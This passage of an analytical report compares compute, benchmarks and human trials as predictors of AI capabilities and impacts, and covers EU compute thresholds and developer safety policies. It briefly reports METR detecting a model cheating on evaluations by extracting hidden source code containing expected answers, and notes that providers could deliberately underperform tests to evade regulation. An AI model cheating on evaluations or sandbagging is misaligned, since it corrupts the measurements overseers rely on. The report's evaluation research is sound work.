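The crowd's forecasts for the two models averaged 8.3 hours, close to the average of METR's corrected results, which was between 7.9 and 8.8 hours (all geometric means). But the crowd expected Codex to lead, and Opus's result was about twice as high as Codex's. The forecasts were enough for anyone who wanted to know roughly how good the next models would be, but a company choosing between these two would have needed METR's test.

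Even this conclusion depends on a few tasks. About 15% of METR's suite is public. METR found that without those tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the crowd's forecast look very accurate. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

### Which way the experts missed

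On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best model's horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by December. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 was at 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

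METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the update's main result is that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is at the top of Cotra's range.

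Most of her error came from the choice of growth rate. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling every seven months gives 16 hours a year later, and a doubling every four months gives 40. Both rates were already in use when she made her forecast. The comparison is approximate, because METR had added longer tasks to its suite by November and "about a work week" is a journalist's summary.

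Another forecast from early 2026 has also been too cautious so far. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of compute spending. Growth has not yet slowed, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year.

Experts also seem to have underestimated how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times. The estimate also rose from about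 1.7 times to 1.9 times when it included recent internal models, which outsiders could not have plotted on a trend line.

But not everyone guessed low. Naam points out that the original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, predicted that models would by now complete tasks several months long. He also reproduces a chart by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is close to METR's November result, so an index can give a good forecast of the general level even when it misplaces individual models.

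### How large a miss counts as a surprise

A forecast can miss because the model is unusual or because the measurement is wrong. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the crowd's forecast of 7.9 hours.

If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that interval implies a typical measurement error of a factor of 1.9. If the forecast is also typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, about the size of the crowd's miss on Opus, the two errors combined give a 95% range of a factor of 4.4 either way. Only a result below 1.8 hours or above 35 hours would then have been a clear surprise. With horizons doubling every four months, a factor of 4.4 is almost nine months of progress.

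The same figures show how much a reader should revise the forecast:

new estimate = forecast × (measurement/forecast)^w

w = (forecast error)²/((forecast error)² + (measurement error)²)

With both errors in logarithms, w is 0.28, so a reader who expected 7.9 hours and then saw METR's 12 should move to about 8.9. This is approximate because the real interval is lopsided. The interval also includes chance variation from which tasks METR happened to choose. That variation partly drops out when someone forecasts METR's next figure from its earlier ones on the same tasks, so a smaller miss could still be a real surprise about how the model does on METR's suite.

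On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 scored six points below the forecast. The benchmark's random error was under two points, so chance explains little of that gap. In early 2026, the time horizon was a more interesting measure than SWE-bench Verified, but less precise.

A model's measured horizon can change substantially without any change in the model. When METR (2026) switched to a larger suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The formula above had predicted 181 minutes for GPT-5, which was higher than METR's first estimate and lower than its second.

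Curve fitting adds another problem, because better results on easy tasks can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to count every task under 15 minutes as a pass, including those it had failed, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. More very long tasks would constrain the far end of the curve, but only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

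METR had no usable measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol to compare with a forecast. In its June summary of the evaluation, METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard tools. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the result as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

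The November update also included work for which forecasters had no trend to extend. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers judge them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The same models were finishing week-long software tasks, and forecasters could not have predicted the failure from the time-horizon curve.

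## Trials and field data: which predictor tracks effects outside the test

Almost every comparison so far has used another benchmark score as the outcome to predict. But a hospital choosing a model wants to know whether its doctors will make fewer mistakes, and a regulator wants to know whether more people could make a dangerous virus with its help. Forecasting a benchmark score accurately may not be enough to predict what people will do with the model.

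Studies of real effects are slow and expensive because they need human participants. To find out whether compute or a benchmark predicts those effects better, researchers have to give people several models that differ in both training compute and benchmark score, then measure what the people achieve. A few experiments have done this for compute.

### What ten times the compute buys

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 language models or no AI. They translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three other translators graded each translation out of seven. A tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time per text by 12.3% and raised the grade by 0.25 points. Earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, rose by 16.1%.

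The gain depended heavily on the translator. For each tenfold increase in compute, translators who had been slow on an unaided first text saved about 90 seconds, while fast translators saved about 20 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. Baseline speed and compute together explained only about 15% of the variation in time. Much of the rest comes from differences between people and texts, so information about the models could not explain all of it.

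Merali (2025) ran a similar experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Their tasks, which included revising a report and analysing a statistical test, took about 26 minutes on average. Tenfold more training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but given the standard error, the true effect could be anything from a 16% saving to a 6% increase. Among participants with access to a model, compute alone accounted for 0.2% of the variation in the logarithm of task time.

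Release date seemed to be a better predictor than compute, with each year of progress cutting the time by 8% (p ≈ 0.04), but the comparison is biased in favor of release date. The release-date regression includes the people without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, while the compute regression leaves them out. The slope for release date therefore includes some of the difference between having a model and having none.

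This problem could be large for grades on analytical tasks, which rose by 0.032 points for each month of release date, or 0.83 points over 26 months. The difference between people with any model and people without one was 0.82 points, so a slope of roughly this size could appear even if every model helped equally. Merali subtracts the compute effect from the release-date effect to attribute 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to better methods, so that split is unreliable too.

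### Equal compute, unequal persuasion

Training compute is a good predictor of how politically persuasive a model is when the models compared were trained with the same methods, but a poor one otherwise. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to change their minds. The effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

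The researchers gave open models of different sizes the same post-training, the training that turns a pretrained model into a usable chatbot. They also tested models that developers had post-trained in their own ways.

| Models | Extra persuasion from ten times the compute, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

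Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed had equal pretraining compute, differed by 3.5 points. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although by outside estimates they used about 5 and 12 times as much compute, respectively.

Hackenburg and colleagues then trained a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, the same as the older GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times as much compute. A regulator looking only at training compute would have missed this improvement, part of which came from extra inference compute.

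The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation tracked persuasion more closely. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training. An evaluator could count claims in simulated conversations without recruiting participants, which would make a cheap benchmark. But Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims in the same conversations whose effects they measured, and nobody has shown that a count made beforehand would predict persuasion as well.

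Accuracy followed a similar pattern to persuasion. With the same post-training, larger models made a higher share of accurate claims. But in one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the older one.

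These experiments measured opinions in a paid survey, not votes. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, so the change was more than politeness towards the chatbot. It is less clear whether people would argue about politics with a model at length if nobody were paying them.

### When people become the limit

A model can do much better work alone than people do when using it. For the analytical tasks in the 2025 experiment, Merali also graded answers that models produced without human help. Those grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.52 working alone and 4.34 with a model. But the grades of people using a model stayed flat as compute rose, with a slope of −0.03 and a 95% interval from about −0.33 to 0.27.

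A benchmark made from these exact tasks would have separated strong models from weak ones, but neither it nor compute would have let an employer predict the quality of the staff's work. Merali's explanation is that people improve a draft that is slightly better than their own work but make an excellent one worse, bringing it closer to their own level. An employer that planned to use the model's answers directly would have good reason to rely on the grade those answers received without human editing.

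This result doesn't apply to all work, since the translators' grades did rise with compute. The consultants and managers also had only a text chatbot with limited tools, and they might have gained more from a model built into their usual software.

*ChatBench* (2025), which compares models answering test questions alone with people answering them with a model's help, also found a smaller gap between two models when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone, but by 9 when people consulted the model immediately and by 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A model's accuracy on a question correlated at only about 0.26 with how much it improved people's answers, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in that improvement.

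These results are evidence against treating a difference in benchmark scores as a difference in usefulness. They can't show whether compute would have predicted usefulness better, because GPT-4o had both more training compute and a higher score than the small Llama model.

Software development has more human steps between the model's work and the final result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Using all the available kinds of tool raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

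The decline is easiest to see for agents that write code alongside a developer:

| Output | Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Changes submitted for review | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a production model in which people still have to review the code and manage each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. In the simplest version, with equal weight on code and human effort and both starting at 1, output is

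output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%. Increasing it tenfold raises output by 26%, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. A company already producing ten times the code could buy a model with a far higher coding score and release hardly any more software. To predict releases, it would need to know how quickly its staff can review code.

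Better models did affect the earlier steps. Among people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, within three weeks of its launch, the effect on commits rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of GitHub's autocomplete tool, whose underlying model didn't change much in the period studied, had no such rise. But newer models usually also have higher benchmark scores, so this rise can't show whether release date or benchmark scores predict the effect better.

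Commits and releases don't measure software quality. Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of quality in four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown but their total use in the first three months had not. Either the extra apps are poor, or people haven't found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest gap between strong scores and a physical result is in biology. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's (2026) post about the trial described next. It was unclear whether such a model could help a beginner do the work.

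Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

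The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. This is strong evidence that the forecast of 27% was too high. The trial is much weaker evidence about how far AI multiplies a beginner's chances. The forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the 95% interval for the observed ratio (0.24 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

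Other results pointed to some benefit, so it would be wrong to summarize the trial as finding no effect. Of the people with AI, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, a larger share of the people with AI reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

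The researchers suggest that benchmarks built from expert-written questions overstate what a beginner can get from a model, since an expert can phrase a precise question and spot a bad answer. When the beginners asked for help assembling DNA, they often received wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Poor use of the models may also have limited their benefit, since 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

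Human trials on a computer can produce very different results from laboratory trials. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The tasks and measures differed from those in the laboratory, so the two ratios aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer that used the computer-based result to forecast laboratory success would probably overestimate it. Adding human users brings a test closer to the real outcome, but a computer-based test still leaves out the physical work.

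Hong and colleagues chose the models using biology benchmarks and gave everyone in the AI group access to every model. The design can therefore show whether high scores are enough for a large effect, but not whether a model's score predicts its effect better than its training compute. Knowing the compute wouldn't have improved the forecast much, because nobody had data linking compute to success in a laboratory.

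The trial gives the developer in the release example a reason to assign a virology benchmark lower specificity, since a high score may flag models that give beginners little practical help. It doesn't justify treating later models as safe, because the models tested dated from mid-2025 and the researchers warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Even a trial that found a large AI benefit would not directly measure actual harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in the likelihood of success with AI, in a hypothetical repeat of the trial, with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their risk forecasts converged after they saw the real trial's results and one another's estimates, though some of the convergence may have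 come from seeing the estimates.

### Disclosed software vulnerabilities

Field data can show a large change without showing its cause. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. The model was about seven months ahead of trend on cyber benchmarks, which mostly test the ability to exploit known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations and found that disclosures were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some flaws take time to appear in public records, so the counts could still rise.

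The model arrived with a lot of money. Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. The number of vulnerabilities found depends on both spending and skill:

vulnerabilities found = spending × vulnerabilities found per dollar

The May count was 3.62 times the baseline. If the organisations had also spent 3.62 times as much on searching, the number of flaws found per dollar would not have changed. If they had doubled their spending, it would have risen by a factor of 1.8. This calculation is rough because each further flaw in the same code tends to be harder to find, so the organisations could have been using a better model even if the number per dollar stayed flat.

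Other evidence is mixed. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers. But the security company AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clearer advances were in judging how serious the flaws were and raising fewer false alarms.

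Researchers could separate skill from spending by giving an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and the same code, then counting the confirmed flaws. The monthly totals can't do this. They also can't test a benchmark as a predictor, because every benchmark for finding flaws in source code had saturated when Epoch AI wrote its analysis. And because the totals measure work by defenders, they are only indirect evidence of what attackers could do.

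### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that tests training compute and a benchmark score as rival predictors of the same human outcome. The studies above each leave out at least one side of the comparison:

| Study | Outcome | Compute tested as a predictor? | Model's own test score tested as a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merali, translators | time, grades and earnings | yes | no |
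| Merali, other professionals | time, grades and earnings | yes | no |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | political opinions | yes | no |
| *ChatBench* | accuracy of people's answers | no | yes |
| Hong and colleagues | laboratory tasks | no | no |
| Demirer and colleagues | code and releases | no | no |
| Epoch AI | disclosed vulnerabilities | no | no |

There is no direct evidence yet on whether benchmarks predict usefulness or harm better or worse than compute. The persuasion experiments found large differences between models that compute did not predict, but a benchmark would add information only if its scores tracked those differences. In Merali's experiment with consultants and managers, the quality of assisted work hardly varied with compute, which left little for a benchmark to explain.

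Researchers could start with existing data by adding benchmark scores to the persuasion results and measuring how much the scores improve predictions based on compute alone. The data cover many participants but few independent models. Of the 13 models in the first persuasion experiment, 12 came from two families, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3, so only a very large improvement from the benchmark would be detectable.

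## Legal rules that sort models by training compute

Legislators needed a rule for deciding which models deserve close attention, and they couldn't wait for a study comparing compute with benchmarks as predictors of harm. The EU chose training compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer in the opening example used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold.

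The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's page on Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory notes, compute is one of the relevant approximations for these capabilities, the threshold should change over time, and benchmarks should supplement it. The law therefore already treats compute as a baseline predictor, with evaluations meant to improve on it.

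### Getting on and off the list

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and if the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

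The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Test results could therefore change a model's classification when a provider claims that a model above the compute threshold is weak, or when the Commission suspects that a model below it is strong. But a provider that gives notice before training has no model to test yet. At best, it could compare its design with existing models, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

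### Why compute comes first

An earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for using compute as an initial filter. A company can estimate its training compute beforehand and calculate it cheaply afterwards. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the company's trade secrets. Evading a threshold is hard because using less compute usually produces a weaker model. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold mostly exempts small firms.

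Heim and Koessler accept that capability evaluations are better proxies for risk than training compute, but evaluators can't run them early or easily enough to decide who must report. They want compute to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to help determine which safeguards the model needs. Decision theory supports this two-stage arrangement when compute, the easier measure to obtain, predicts risk reasonably well.

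The timing argument for using training compute is convincing, because no benchmark can give a regulator as much notice. According to Erben and colleagues, a developer has a rough idea of its maximum compute 3 to 12 months before training, and a reliable estimate once it commits the chips, usually in the last few weeks before training starts.

Training compute is hard to dispute as far as the arithmetic goes. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, the 6ND shortcut gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. The difference hardly matters when the threshold is a round power of ten.

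People disagree more about what to count. Unlike the Commission, Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, but cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Neither way of counting captures these gains, because adding 1% to the total barely changes it, even if that 1% has the effect of a fivefold increase.

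### Missed models and needless flags

Any single compute threshold will miss some capable models and catch some weak ones. A second study for the Joint Research Centre helps give a rough idea of how many. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) ran four benchmarks on 33 models and combined the results into one capability score. Epoch AI gives compute figures for nine of those models, if we ignore minor version differences.

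A regulator that wanted to catch every model at least as capable as GPT-4o, the study's illustrative reference, would need to catch four of the nine models: GPT-4o itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-72B.

| Compute threshold (FLOP) | Capable models missed (of 4) | Weaker models flagged (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | none | 4: Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
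| 10²⁵ | 1: Qwen2.5-72B | 3: Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 2: Qwen2.5-72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1: Llama 3.1 405B |
| 10²⁶ | all 4 | none |

No threshold sorts all nine models correctly, because Llama 3.1 405B used almost five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B and scored lower. If missing a capable model is ten times as bad as flagging a weaker one, the same ratio as in the release example, the total losses from top to bottom are 4, 13, 21 and 40, so the lowest threshold is the best of the four. A regulator short of staff would give each needless flag more weight, and a lower threshold would also flag many models outside this small sample.

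The table probably overstates how well compute sorts models by capability. Epoch AI estimated the compute of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and both Claude models largely from their benchmark scores, so for those models the comparison is partly circular. In a check on models with known compute, such estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The table also omits OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, for which there are no figures. Both scored far above GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks both used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. In compute's favor, the models in the last column have been shown only to be weaker than GPT-4o on four tests, not to be harmless.

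### The proposal to raise the threshold

The outside experts who wrote studies for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, don't speak for the Commission. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, reviewing it twice a year, and aiming to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold over time, but Erben and colleagues give more weight to the regulator's limited capacity and to the growing number of older models above 10²⁵ FLOP that probably pose no systemic risk.

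If Epoch AI's projections are right, the new threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would catch the intended number of models for only about a year. In mid-2025, Epoch AI had training compute figures above 10²⁵ FLOP for 25 models. Only two of them, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4, were above 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

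Another option is to set the threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth. In mid-2025, that would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, and six of those 25 models would have exceeded it. The threshold would rise automatically as the largest training runs grew. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers couldn't plan around a moving threshold, and that a leading company could shift it by choosing what to disclose.

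### A capability threshold from benchmarks

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose to measure capability directly, using the method of Ruan and colleagues:

1. The regulator collects scores for many models on a set of general benchmarks. The worked example uses MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and HumanEval.
2. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its spread.
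3. It finds the first principal component, which accounted for 69% of the variation in the example, and uses its weights to turn any model's results into one score.
4. It picks a reference model that it considers borderline. Models that score at least as high have high-impact capabilities.

To score a model in the example, the regulator multiplies each result, written as a fraction, by that benchmark's weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. For GPT-4o the products are:

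| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.44 |
| MATH Level 5 | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.79 |

They add up to 6.23, which gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, or 0.99 with unrounded weights. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.11. The four benchmarks carry nearly equal weight after rescaling, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simple average, which more people would understand.

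They suggest testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. The rest take GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Models that pass both go on to the remaining benchmarks, which in the full proposal include expensive software and machine-learning tasks. The first stage alone would have ended testing for 19 of the 33 models, and neither of the first two stages would have excluded any of the nine that scored at least as high as GPT-4o.

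One of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. V3 ranked fifth of the 33 and R1 ranked 31st, because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues say their test of R1 was broken and a real system would need much more rigour. Still, an honest mistake in elicitation would have excused a model that deserved scrutiny, and a provider that wanted to avoid regulation could try to get the same result on purpose. The proposal counters this with a fixed test procedure, and if the regulator gets a much better result using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result counts.

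Small errors can also change a model's legal classification when its score is close to the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about 2.5 percentage points to every result and found that the ranking of the 33 models hardly changed. But Mistral Large was only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and with the weights above, independent errors of one point on each benchmark would typically move a score by 0.05. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring more runs for any model close to the reference.

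The score would include o3-mini, which a compute threshold probably misses. But like any general index, it could miss a model trained narrowly for hacking or biology. The score also goes out of date quickly. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic reference than GPT-4o, and they recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

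This method can't replace the compute threshold because it needs a finished model, but it could supply evidence for a rebuttal or a designation at modest cost. As a rule of thumb, the proposal considers a benchmark too demanding if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes a skilled person more than three days.

### Where the threshold stands

Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a list that ends in mid-2025. It thought another 22 were below that threshold but couldn't rule them out. The number above the threshold is certainly higher today. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

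Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, by the summer of 2025, France and Germany had pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The amendments to the Act that entered into force in July 2026 postponed other duties but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, not those for general-purpose models.

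Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. With 103 to 306 models, each person would have roughly three to nine. If the threshold stayed the same, the unit would then have to choose which models to examine, and compute alone would be little help because all of them would be above the threshold.

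American rules have used a higher figure. The federal executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 uses the same figure. Any developer of such a model has some reporting duties, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure, and amendments agreed when the governor signed it added the same revenue threshold. Revenue is a reasonable guide to who can afford compliance, but it doesn't indicate what a model can do, so a start-up without sales and a large company could train identical models and have different duties.

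## Release decisions at the developers: which evidence decided them

In their early safety policies, AI companies also used growth in compute to decide when a model needed new tests. The results of those tests were meant to determine the safeguards.

### Growth in compute as a trigger for testing

The policies measured growth in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra compute. A method that gets the same result from half the compute doubles a model's effective compute. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to evaluate its frontier models at every doubling of effective compute during training, a promise quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's rule, restated in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning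 and other work to draw out capabilities. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, and they give a formula linking capability to the time horizon. Both can be used to estimate roughly how far a model could improve before each trigger.

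| Developer | Trigger in effective compute | Time for better methods alone to reach it | Growth in the time horizon by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2-fold | 5 months | 1.5-fold |
| Anthropic | 4-fold | 9 months | 2.4-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold | 12 months | 3-fold |

If a developer had added no compute, the fine-tuning clauses at Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore have applied first. The table shows average improvement, but one dangerous skill could improve much faster.

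Under this rule, Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, required no new tests for catastrophic risks because it met neither of Anthropic's criteria relative to Opus 4. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated ones anyway, along with shorter versions of its usual safety tests. The new model gave harmless answers to 98.8% of harmful requests, compared with 97.3% for Opus 4, and in simulated conversations it cooperated with flagrant misuse about 25% less often. Anthropic released it with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4. The prediction that little had changed was roughly right. Anthropic could not have predicted the improvement in refusals from compute, but the improvement gave it no reason to act differently.

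By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published safety policies. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the policies define capability thresholds and nine cover how often to evaluate. xAI and Magic give numerical benchmarks much more weight than most of the others. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under the new version, if a model is "significantly more capable" than the models in the company's last risk report, Anthropic has to publish how the new model changes that report's analysis. What counts as significant is a judgement that depends mainly on test results.

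### Claude Mythos Preview and the bend in the trend

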